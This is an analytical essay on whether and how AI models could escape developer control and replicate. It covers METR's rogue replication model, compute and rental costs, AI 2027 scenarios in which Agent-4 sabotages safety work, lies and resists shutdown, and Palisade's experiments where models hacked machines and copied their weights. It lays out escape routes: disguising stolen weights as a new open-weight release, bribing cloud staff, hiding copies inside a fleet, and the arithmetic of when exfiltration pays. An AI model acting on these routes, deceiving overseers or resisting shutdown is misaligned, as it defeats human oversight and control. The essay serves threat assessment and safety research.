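- **Rearranging the weights regularly.** The model works as before, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. An attacker could undo this for a single layer at little cost, although recovering a whole model looked much harder.
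- **Watermarking.** The developer hides a short code in the weights that records where and when it made that copy. Marking a layer took a tenth of a second, and the code survived further training.

They considered watermarking the most promising because it is cheap and reliable, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Watermarking also can't stop a theft. It helps the developer prove where a copy came from, and perhaps find the leak, once somebody can examine the stolen file. A state that ran the model in a secret data center would have no reason to allow that.

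### A limit on spies and models alike

An upload limit works equally well against a spy and against the model itself, so developers can guard against self-exfiltration without first settling whether their model would attempt it. Dean relies on this overlap when he lowers the chance that DeepCent's best AI copies itself out in December 2027 from 50% to 10%, reasoning that the strongest security is in place by then.

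A model does have an advantage over most spies because it may have written the security software. Tern could hide a way around the limit in one of the changes it proposes to Calder's servers. Redwood Research proposes enforcing the limit with equipment too simple to need much software. Calder could install an outgoing cable that physically can't carry data quickly, and split its signal among several independent counters, each built from different parts. Counting data is much simpler than deciding whether an agent's commands are harmless, so people can check the equipment without understanding the model.

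The size of the weights gives almost no protection against someone who carries them out on a drive. An 8 TB solid-state drive fits in a pocket, and K3's file would fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Redwood Research proposes a data center with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where staff work in groups that watch one another and guards search everyone who leaves. This is practical for a building that few people need to enter, but less so for a company whose researchers use the weights every day. Dean assumed that around 1,000 people at each leading American startup used them daily in late 2024. In AI 2027, some Chinese officials suggest sending human agents into a data center because OpenBrain's connections are closed.

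Insiders can also take things that the limit never covered. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that over about a year he uploaded more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and data centers to his personal cloud account. Even at 1 MB per page, that would be only about 2 GB. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device behind the television in an executive meeting room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication he had taken weights. If the charge is true, he was after conversations, which a limit on a data center would not have protected.

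Some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to remember. Dean estimates that a spy who stole 1 kilobyte a month, less than a page of text, could get a useful share of a leading company's newest ideas. Stealing the weights would take about 2 terabytes a month, two billion times as much. In AI 2027, the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees to stop leaks of such ideas, and only then catches the last Chinese spy, months after the weights are secure.

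Such secrets are useful mainly to someone who can afford to train a model. In the scenario, Russia's spies steal them routinely, but Russia gains little because it has no comparable AI project. A page of training methods is also a poor substitute for the weights if an AI is trying to run somewhere else. A stolen access key, only a few dozen characters long, would be more useful because it would let a scaffold that had left without the weights keep using them remotely.

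## Where would an escaped model find chips and money?

In November 2024 the AI evaluator METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, the fullest early analysis of whether an escaped AI could get its own chips and money. Joshua Clymer, who published his story about U3 a few months later, wrote it with Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. In rogue replication, AI agents outside human control get money and compute and use them to run more copies of themselves.

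### METR's chain of steps

For an escaped model to do serious harm, it first has to leave its developer's control. Somebody might steal or publish its weights, or the model might copy itself out. Some copies then have to run with nobody directing them, earning money and spending it on chips to run more copies, until the population is large enough to matter. METR set that threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and Clymer later gave U3's hidden clusters the same amount. Finally, the population has to survive attempts to shut it down for long enough to do the harm.

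As a source of money, METR looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a company to pay them. It estimated that agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Losses reported to the FBI came to about $2.8 billion in 2024, and 5% of that is only $140 million. For METR's estimate to hold, the market would have to be at least $4 billion, which is plausible if one adds losses abroad and unreported losses.

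METR did not expect basic identity checks to keep agents with that much money from getting chips. If the checks did work, the agents could still buy gaming graphics cards, which METR estimated make up about a tenth of the world's inference compute. METR consulted outside experts about shutdown and concluded that agents could spread themselves over many small hidden clusters, and that it would be impractical for authorities to find and shut down most of them.

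METR found no decisive barrier, but its researchers disagreed about whether rogue populations would ever become an important threat. One reason for doubt is that several steps must all succeed. If there are five steps and each has a 70% chance of succeeding, all five succeed about 17% of the time. Another is that criminals can use the same models for the same frauds, and they already have bank accounts and somewhere to live, so a rogue population might add little to the harm they do.

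### What has changed since 2024

An agent no longer needs stolen weights to be close to the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattack skills. The weights of such a model are already publicly available, so the first step in METR's chain has already happened.

But the best open-weight models have grown. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest well-known one when METR was writing, had 405 billion parameters, and at 8 bits per parameter it fitted on one server with eight H100s. Kimi K3 took 32 H100s in Hyperstack's test. METR's 10,000 H100s would hold 1,250 copies of Llama 3.1 but only 312 of K3. K3 is much more capable, but each copy needs four times as much hardware before it can start.

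This growth has also made the gaming cards a weaker fallback, because only much smaller models fit on one, and those models are months further behind the frontier.

There is also evidence about why an agent might take resources that nobody offered it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's 2026 study of agents inside AI companies and traces the motive to training, which rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find. METR reported in the study that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". Such an agent might well take spare chips to finish a job. The cheating is a weaker reason to expect an agent to run a criminal business for years, because the agents were cheating on tasks that people had set.

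### Ten thousand chips out of twenty million

The world's stock of AI chips has grown so much that METR's threshold is now a very small part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (This count is later and larger than the 15 million used above to check Clippy's purchases.) Between 12 and 16 million were probably running, since new chips take months to install. The stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Data Insights*. If that rate continues through 2026, total sales will reach about 52 million by the end of December.

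*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, estimated that there were 8.5 million chips at the end of 2024. It predicted 18 million for the end of 2025 and 40 million for the end of 2026, so the scenario was a little low. METR's figure of 10,000 chips was about one in 850 of the stock at the end of 2024 and one in 2,000 a year later. It is now about one in 5,000.

These counts are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. H100-equivalents also measure a chip's speed, not its memory, and memory determines whether a large model fits. Dean counts the B200 as 2.5 H100s, and the B300 is about as fast. The eight B300s that can run K3 therefore count as about 20 H100-equivalents, but Hyperstack needed 32 H100s to run the same model.

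Most of these chips are already committed. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. They use much of it themselves or rent it to AI developers in very large deals. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half the total, which leaves millions of H100-equivalents for everyone else, including companies that run recommendation systems or serve open-weight models. Nobody publishes how many can be rented at short notice. But OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a rogue population at METR's threshold would be a small customer by comparison.

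An escaped model might be outbid for chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI started with 20% of the world's compute and their compute kept growing a third faster than the total, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Everyone else, including an escaped model, would be competing for the rest.

### What the rent comes to

Chip rental prices have already risen. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report on data from Silicon Data, says the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to close to $3 in August. The market data firm Ornn also found an increase, but two reports of its October figures differ on the size. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% since January, and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54%. Either increase would bring an hourly price of $2 to somewhere near $3.

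List prices at the cloud company Nebius are higher. From October 1 it charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $9.50 for a B300, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). The B300 price is more than four times the largest cloud companies' $2.20. At $9.50 each, Tern's 24 chips would cost $228 an hour, or about $2 million a year.

China also has a rental market, although American export rules are meant to keep H100s out of the country. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* describes a Beijing buyer who offered 88,000 yuan a month for each of 16 to 32 servers in October 2026. With eight chips per server, that is about 15 yuan per chip per hour, or $2.15 at 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

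| Price of an H100 in 2026 | Per hour | One copy of Kimi K3 (32 H100s), per hour | 10,000 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate, January | About $2 | $64 | $175 million |
| Bid in Beijing, October | About $2.15 | $69 | $188 million |
| Market rate, August | About $3 | $96 | $263 million |
| Nebius list price, October | $4.50 | $144 | $394 million |

METR's calculations still hold at these prices, but only narrowly. At $3 an hour, $300 million a year would rent about 11,400 H100s. The $140 million from the FBI's narrower count would rent 5,300, about half the threshold. Newer chips would be cheaper for a large model. At Nebius's prices, running K3 costs $76 an hour on eight B300s, about half the cost on 32 H100s.

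Hidden clusters need chips owned by the AI or by somebody acting for it. Dean put the total cost of owning AI hardware in 2026 at about $20,000 per H100-equivalent, so 10,000 would cost $200 million. Renting them for a year costs about the same, but a buyer needs the money sooner. The machines would draw about 7 megawatts at Dean's figure of 700 watts each, as much as nearly 6,000 American homes use on average. If they were split among a hundred sites, each site would draw 70 kilowatts, enough for five copies of K3 on B300s. A small factory can use that much, so electricity use alone would not reveal such a site. Each site would still need a lease and somebody to repair the machines.

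### Earning the rent honestly

An agent could also earn money legally, for example by programming or translating. Hyperstack's server had room for 49 conversations at once. If 49 agents always had work, each would have to earn about $2 an hour to cover the rent at the August price.

A rogue copy of K3 would compete with companies selling the same model, so earning $2 an hour is harder than it looks, even though that would be very low pay for a person doing that kind of work. At Nebius's list price and the speed SemiAnalysis measured on B300s, a million tokens cost $0.43, compared with $0.10 for the largest cloud companies. Customers can buy K3's work from a company with lower costs, without having to wonder who is behind the account. The agent's profit would have to come from customers who don't know this, or from work that legitimate companies refuse to do.

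A stolen frontier model would have an advantage at first because it could do work that no open-weight model could, but open-weight models would catch up within months. This may be why METR looked at fraud. Agents committing fraud don't need to undercut competitors, but they have to avoid getting caught, which gets harder the more money they need because more victims will complain.

### One ten-millionth of the world's compute

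In AI 2027, Agent-2 can escape and replicate by January 2027, although nobody knows whether it would want to. The post *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* objects that a model so expensive to run could copy itself to only a few servers, and that their administrators would surely notice.

A commenter who defended the scenario replied with a rough estimate. OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI compute and could run something like a million copies of Agent-2 on it. Each copy would therefore need about one part in 6.7 million of the world's compute, which the commenter rounded to one ten-millionth. Many servers must be at least that large, including some at universities and a few owned by hobbyists. Agent-2 could try to hack all of them and accept that some owners would catch it, or it could try only the least secure 0.1% and hope to avoid being caught.

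The estimate of a ten-millionth of the world's compute is too low for a copy that runs alone. In Dean's forecast, the world has 38 million H100-equivalents while OpenBrain is training Agent-2, and a ten-millionth of that is about four H100s. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, but Agent-2's file is 3 TB in the scene where China steals it.

The mistake comes from the word "copy", because a company that runs a million copies doesn't load the weights a million times. In one of Dean's examples, one imagined 2027 chip with 17.8 TB of memory holds 5 TB of weights and uses them for 440 conversations at once, each of which he counts as a parallel copy. Dividing OpenBrain's compute by a million gives the compute needed for one more conversation on a machine that already has the weights, whereas an escaped agent on a new server would first have to load all the weights.

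Holding Agent-2's 3 TB in memory takes at least 38 H100s, or one millionth of the world's compute. The commenter's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, and the corrected figure rules out hobbyists' machines and many university ones. The argument could still hold, because a millionth is very little. If all the world's chips were in clusters of exactly the right size, there would be a million places to run Agent-2, but the five largest owners hold most of the chips in enormous data centers. That leaves far fewer separate administrators to fool, and they tend to be more competent.

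The commenter also mentioned a way around the administrators, which is to pay them. That is what happens in a variant of the scenario.

### A hundred thousand rogues, then a million

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) builds on AI 2027 but diverges from it in mid-2026, when a company releases the weights of a model that can survive by itself. Some people deploy the model carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies to replicate, with instructions and some cryptocurrency to get started.

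By November 2026 about 100,000 instances are running. Ånestrand divides them by purpose:

- **Earning money (70%).** Most of these pay part of their income to the people or companies that launched them. The others earn only to make more copies.
- **Cyberwarfare (20%).** Governments launch these and pay for them at first, because a rogue AI is hard to trace to any country.
- **Other goals (7%).** These range from helping as many people as possible to spreading a particular message.
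- **Destruction (3%).** Governments concentrate on shutting these down, but new ones keep appearing.

Most of these AIs never escaped. Ånestrand calls them rogue because nobody can control them any longer, even if they still follow their original instructions and send money to their human owners. Those owners supply the starting capital, which an AI that had copied itself out of a lab would have to find alone.

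In early 2027 the United States uses Agent-2 for cyberattacks on China and lets it act autonomously, and some instances rent their own compute. A cloud company notices several accounts that pay in cryptocurrency and run jobs needing a huge amount of memory, and guesses that the customer is a very capable AI. The critic of AI 2027 expected administrators to notice this kind of activity. But the company, or perhaps one dishonest employee, doesn't report it, because the authorities would probably confiscate the weights and pay nothing. Whoever found the weights sells access to them on the dark web instead.

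Governments respond by making cloud companies check their customers' identities very thoroughly. The companies object because rogue AIs bring them business, and Agent-2 gets past most of the checks anyway. By April there are about a million rogue instances.

Whether those numbers are affordable depends on whether each instance needs its own copy of the weights. If it did, and each copy took 32 H100s as K3 would, 100,000 instances would use 3.2 million H100s. A million would use 32 million, more than all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If 49 instances shared each copy, 100,000 would need about 65,000 H100s and cost $1.7 billion a year at $3 per H100 per hour. A million would cost $17 billion a year. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, so fraud alone could hardly support a million instances. The scenario also needs the legal work and the government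 money, and probably models smaller than Agent-2.

A reader thought the rogues would build up more power among humans. Ånestrand replied that he had also expected larger effects at first, but that Agent-2 is too large for the rogue population to exceed a few million.

The date of the first count has now passed. Epoch AI and Ipsos polled American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence against a population of 100,000, because it could be spread around the world or mostly attack companies. But it suggests that any such population had not yet become the public nuisance that Ånestrand describes.

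His ending is fairly hopeful. The constant trouble from rogue AIs gives governments a lasting reason to cooperate, and the threat from the later model Agent-4 pushes the United States and China to work together sooner and more sincerely than in AI 2027. The world settles into two equally powerful halves, which expand into the solar system together while superintelligent AIs, bound by a treaty, oversee them. The rogues' early weakness helps bring this about, because they lack the compute to improve themselves much and so frighten people for months before anything more dangerous arrives.

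### Passing as a new release

Goedecke proposed a plan in 2026 that requires neither fraud nor rent. He estimated that a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos might need 20 or 30 B300 chips, and agreed that somebody would notice if the model took them over. He asked whether a model could instead get people to provide the chips willingly.

Companies such as Together and Fireworks make money by hosting open-weight models, and they rush to offer every good new one. In Goedecke's story, a model under test at an AI lab obtains its own weights and publishes them as the work of an unknown startup. The hosts compete to run it, and customers connect it to their agents. The real developer will probably recognise the model from its technical details, but by then too many people have the file to withdraw it. If the United States bans the model, somebody in another country will host it.

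At Nebius's prices, 20 to 30 B300s cost between $1.7 million and $2.5 million a year. An escaped model that rented them would have to earn that much for each copy of its weights. If the model is in disguise, its hosts pay for the chips and buy more whenever demand grows. It doesn't have to hide its memory use or pass an identity check, because the registered customer is a real company. Popular open-weight models have tens of millions of users, far more than the number of instances in Ånestrand's scenario.

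Goedecke admits that getting the file out is still the hard part. He thinks the disguise would look only a little suspicious, because DeepSeek was also fairly obscure before its first release. The comparison is weaker for a model near the frontier, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and people would ask where an unknown startup had found the money and the chips. Publishing the file also lets the real developer check it for a watermark.

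The model gives up any control over what its copies do. They would not remember escaping or share any memory, and they would have no common plan unless they somehow made one later. Each would start with whatever prompt a customer wrote, and most would spend their time fixing code. Hosts could retrain the model, and users could train its odder preferences out of it. When a better model came along, hosts would switch off the old one to free its chips for the new one.

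Goedecke still counts this as an escape, because the copies would tend to think alike and would have some opportunity to reflect while they worked. He compares being a good coding agent to a person holding down a job. The plan is excellent if the model's goal is for as many copies as possible to exist, and it would cost the model almost nothing. It is much less suited to building a particular thing or taking over a particular institution, because the millions of copies would be doing what other people told them to do.

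A shared tendency could still matter without a plan. If every copy slightly favoured weaker security in the code it wrote, the effect across millions of users would be large, even if the copies never communicated. But the model's file would be public, so researchers could test it for this tendency as often as they liked.

An AI that needs many chips, secrecy and coordination can get all three only where it was built. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), another variant of AI 2027, Agent-4 considers copying its weights out but keeps this as a last resort. Outside, it would have little compute and no powerful allies, and if anyone caught it leaving, it would have no innocent explanation.

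## Why do some newer stories keep the AI inside the data center?

In the original AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't keep escape even as a last resort. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that it does nothing as dramatic as trying to leave its data center, and ask, "why would it?" Earlier takeover stories often had the AI escape. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says this is possible but not the most likely course, because the drawbacks for the AI, such as somebody eventually noticing, would probably outweigh the benefits.

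### What leaving would cost

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers tried to give it. If it left, it would lose nearly all its hardware. The scenario puts 60% of China's AI compute, 5 million H100-equivalents, at a single site in August 2027 and gives OpenBrain twice as much compute as all of China, which works out to about 17 million H100-equivalents. METR's threshold for a rogue population large enough to matter was 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 1/1,700 of OpenBrain's total.

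Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks an AI running unmonitored inside a company as a worse threat than self-exfiltration, partly because an outside copy would have so much less compute that others with similar models would outpace it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets from Agent-4 to Agent-5 in about two months, so an escaped Agent-4 would soon face a much better model running on far more chips.

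Staying is also less work. OpenBrain's servers already hold the weights, and OpenBrain pays for the electricity and repairs. To leave, Agent-4 would have to copy its weights, which Dean forecasts at 5 to 8 TB, through connections that OpenBrain restricted after Agent-2 was stolen.

OpenBrain wants Agent-4's work above all. It rewards a useful model with more responsibility and eventually the job of designing the next model. If the company caught Agent-4 leaving, it would give that job to something else.

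The AI Futures Project lists some reasons a misaligned AI might leave anyway. It might not know how to pass its goals on to a successor. Getting caught might not be so bad, because a company in a race might retrain the remaining copies hastily and badly. Copies outside could also act quickly and aggressively, since they would no longer need anyone's approval.

An AI can copy its weights out and still stay in the data center, because copying leaves the original in place, but doing so puts its position inside at risk. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the company will shut the AI down if it simply stays, and that copying itself out adds a further chance *d*. Suppose also that an outside copy is worth a tenth as much to the AI as its place in the company, and matters only if it loses that place. If its place has a value of 1, copying reduces the expected value of that place by *d* and adds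 0.1 × (*q* + *d*) from the outside copy, so it is worthwhile only if *d* is less than a ninth of *q*. An AI that put *q* at 9% would accept an added risk of up to 1%, and one that put it at 45% would accept up to 5%.

The AI therefore has less reason to stay as the company grows more suspicious of it. In the variant of AI 2027, Agent-4 starts carrying out its plans to leave once researchers circulate a memo about it.

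### How Agent-4 and Agent-5 gain power

In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They work like a company within the company, and a year of subjective time passes for them every week. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, a single copy doesn't care whether it is switched off, since this happens all the time in ordinary research. An individual copy therefore has no reason to run away, but the collective does try to preserve itself and gain influence, much as human organisations do.

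Agent-4 does most of the work people give it, because they would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful. It holds back on the small part of safety research that might expose it or show people how to control it. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's written rules. Sable has a similar idea when it replaces Sable-mini's weights, but it has to tamper with Galvanic's model to do so, whereas OpenBrain has asked Agent-4 to design Agent-5.

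OpenBrain finds evidence against Agent-4, but no proof. Tests by the older Agent-3 suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging some safety work, and tools that examine its internal activity show it thinking about deception and takeover more than its work requires. By then, Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 until it understands what is happening, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

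A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and the government sets up a committee to run OpenBrain jointly with the company's leaders. The scenario then splits into two endings that differ by two members' votes. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

If the committee carries on, Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, having built it around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which share a memory, and uses older models, including Agent-4, to watch them. Agent-5 shows the committee how much it could do with more freedom, from running power plants to winning the arms race with China, and the committee grants it that freedom.

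By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it mostly follows the rules and makes itself useful. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that December was probably the last month when humans had a plausible chance of keeping control. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's compute, although people still nominally supervise it.

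Agent-5 still needs people to make chips and keep the power on, so it persuades the US military to fear Chinese weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries create special economic zones where AIs direct the building of factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs arrange for a joint successor to replace them, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. People keep giving Agent-4 and Agent-5 more machines, and neither ever smuggles out its weights.

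The story depends much more on the race with China than on superhuman persuasion. Without a rival two months behind, the committee would have little reason to keep using a model that its own safety team distrusts. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe that Agent-5 is safe.

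### The odds of getting control and getting out

Dean estimated how likely OpenBrain's best internal model would be to succeed at taking over its servers or copying itself out.

| What the AI achieves | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion (it runs unmonitored work) | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion (it controls a whole cluster, power switches included) | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
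| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

These are the chances that the AI would succeed if it tried, and they don't measure how likely it is to try. They add up to more than 100% because one AI could do all three.

The numbers are less precise than they look. They start from a January 2025 poll of ten people at an online session on AI security. Respondents estimated how good at hacking an AI would have to be to take control of its own server in a data center at security level SL4, and how good to copy itself out. The poll measured skill in days. Roughly, an AI at the 100-day level can do half of the hacking tasks that would take five top professionals 100 days. The answers came to 271 days for taking control and 303 for copying itself out.

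The second figure is only 12% higher than the first. In Dean's forecast, the hacking skill of OpenBrain's AI grows 500-fold between August and December 2027. At that rate, the AI would go from one level to the other in about two days. Judging by the poll alone, the AI should be almost as likely to escape as to take control.

Most of the gap between 80% and 30% therefore comes from Dean's own adjustments. He lowered the chances because the weights file would be very large and security would be extreme, with OpenBrain at SL5 by December instead of the SL4 in the question. Dean also cut the chance of self-exfiltration by DeepCent's AI from 50% to 10%, while its chance of partial subversion is 50%.

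Cutting self-exfiltration more than the others makes sense, because SL5 is about keeping weights in, and an AI that takes over servers already holding its weights doesn't need to get them out. But the size of the cut is a guess. Full subversion's place between the other two also seems to rest on Dean's judgment, since none of the polls he lists asked about it. If he had cut self-exfiltration only to 60%, it would have ranked as more likely than taking over a cluster.

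His 1% estimate for December 2026 may be too low for the smallest cases, because METR found that AI companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments by early 2026.

### A thousand copies out of a million

Hidden inference is more useful to an AI when its developer runs a huge number of copies, because even a tiny share of them can do a lot of work. Suppose Calder runs a million copies of Tern, and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 copies, do work that nobody ordered. Each works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so at human speed they put in as many hours as 4,200 people.

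| Fleet | Copies in 0.1% of it | Thinking speed | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern, 1,000,000 copies | 1,000 | Human | 4,200 |
| Tern, 1,000,000 copies | 1,000 | 50 times human | 210,000 |
| Agent-3 in March 2027, 200,000 copies | 200 | 30 times human | 25,200 |
| Agent-4 in September 2027, 300,000 copies | 300 | 50 times human | 63,000 |

Counting hours alone overstates how much work the copies would get done. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 as equivalent to only 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. If it also took four copies of Tern to replace one programmer, the 1,000 copies at human speed would do the work of about 1,050 full-time programmers.

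Adding programmers also speeds up AI research only to a limited extent. All of Agent-3's copies together make OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast, partly because the company needs chips to test each idea. A hidden group with 0.1% of the fleet could plan, write and program a lot, but it would need far more compute to train a new frontier model.

The hidden copies would cost Calder very little compared with the rest of the fleet. If Tern needed no more hardware than Kimi K3 did at Hyperstack (32 H100s for 49 conversations), the thousand copies would take up 672 H100s. Renting those chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $18 million a year. An escaped Tern would have to earn that money, but it is a thousandth of what Calder already spends on running Tern. The total bill would hardly change, so Calder would have to know what each copy of Tern was doing to notice the hidden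 ones.

The variant of AI 2027 by the AI Futures Project contains a clear case of hidden inference. DeepCent lets its own model, Deep-1, study a stolen copy of Agent-4. Deep-1 secretly starts a few copies of Agent-4 and talks with them, and the two AIs agree to work together against the humans.

Agent-4's plot at OpenBrain is a less obvious case. OpenBrain knows that all 300,000 copies are running, and it ordered the research on Agent-5, but it doesn't know that the copies are designing Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. A complete list of running models would have revealed what Deep-1 was doing, but it wouldn't have revealed Agent-4's plot.

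### Why nobody switches it off

A hidden run still uses machines that their owner can find. Redwood Research points out that the owner can also reliably shut them down, though at some expense.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain and the government agree in August 2027 on an emergency shutdown system for any data center where they detect something suspicious. The intelligence agencies are mainly worried that an AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. A footnote compares this to Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and returned with the Aztecs' enemies to destroy it. The committee doesn't have to worry about that kind of escape when it votes on Agent-4, because Agent-4 is still in OpenBrain's data centers.

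In Kokotajlo and Lifland's ending where the committee slows down, OpenBrain succeeds in controlling its AI, Agent-4. It locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so that they can communicate only in English. Researchers then question isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies, and OpenBrain gets enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70 times, but the safer model that replaces it speeds it up only 20 times. OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent, and the President has to force other American companies to sell it most of their compute.

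In the other ending, the people who could switch the AI off either don't know that they should or don't want to. At first they have only circumstantial evidence. Later Agent-5 controls what evidence the committee sees, and officials depend on it heavily. The scenario compares losing it to having to work without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend.

The two explanations apply at different times. If Calder discovered a thousand hidden copies of Tern early on, it could stop them without losing anything it wanted, so they would be safe only while Calder didn't know about them. Calder's reluctance to shut them down starts to protect them once it can't stop the hidden work without also stopping the work it needs. Dean's definition of partial subversion includes this situation, because people may have to shut the computers down entirely to regain control.

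The AI Futures Project's variant describes the harm a very large shutdown might do. At the start of 2028, countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute to enforce a treaty. Only 13% had been serving outside users, so companies can protect much of that service, but they still have to limit how much customers use and temporarily withdraw their most expensive models. The economy is in disarray, and some people fear it will collapse. A government that expected this would want very good evidence before ordering a shutdown.

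In his comments on the variant, Kokotajlo admitted that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thought it would probably resist in some way, perhaps by escaping. In the variant, Agent-4 expects trouble and lets Chinese hackers steal its weights before the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. When DeepCent decides to freeze its copies of Agent-4 too, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud companies around the world.

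Agent-4 then publishes the weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it, despite the threat of American sanctions. But Agent-4 does much worse outside the data center than Agent-5 does by staying inside. Even with China's AI as an ally, it has only about a 10% chance of taking over the world. It expects to lose ground as the United States uses its greater compute to build better models, so it settles for a quarter of outer space.

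## What have experiments and real incidents shown?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a frontier model copying its own weights to a machine outside its developer's control. Smaller open-weight models have copied themselves from one computer to another in tests. Frontier models have got out of their sandboxes and attacked another company, but they were still running on their developer's chips.

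### Models that copied themselves

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published the first test in which a model broke into a computer and then set up a working copy of itself there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) started each agent on one machine and told it to take over a second. The agent then had to copy a model's weights and scaffold to the second machine, install the software that runs the model, and start it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

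The largest model that copied itself was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion parameters, takes up about 119 GB and ran on two Nvidia H100 chips. Three smaller Qwen models each ran on a single A100, an older chip. Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights, so in these tests they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
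|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4, from March 2026, produced a working copy in 33% of runs, and the two earlier GPT-5 models never did. All these figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 19% to 7%.

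The Claude models found breaking in easier than the steps that followed. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Opus 4.5 usually copied the file but then couldn't get the model to answer. The worms of older fiction didn't face this problem, because a copy could run as soon as it arrived. The models improved quickly, and Opus 4.6 completed every step in 29 of 36 runs.

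The targets were much easier than real ones, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each had a single, simple flaw and none of the defenses that a company would normally run. Each also stored the login details for the whole machine in a place where real web applications rarely keep them. The agent knew the target's address in advance, and the target always had enough AI chips to run the model. Air and colleagues expect the main difficulty outside a laboratory to be finding servers that have such chips and that a model can break into. They didn't test that step, so nobody can estimate from their figures how fast such a model would spread on the real internet.

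The experiments showed that a copy can make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and took over others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped it.

Such chains were probably rare for the larger model. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If each copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed about one time in a thousand. A copy that could keep trying would do better, but the victims would have more failed break-ins to notice.

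A frontier model would also be harder to copy. Kimi K3's file is 13 times as large as Qwen3.5-122B's, and some of Palisade's runs already failed because the transfer took too long. In the main experiments, the file only had to move between two isolated environments on the same server. Running K3 on H100s also requires four connected servers, so an agent would have to take over all four and get them to work as one.

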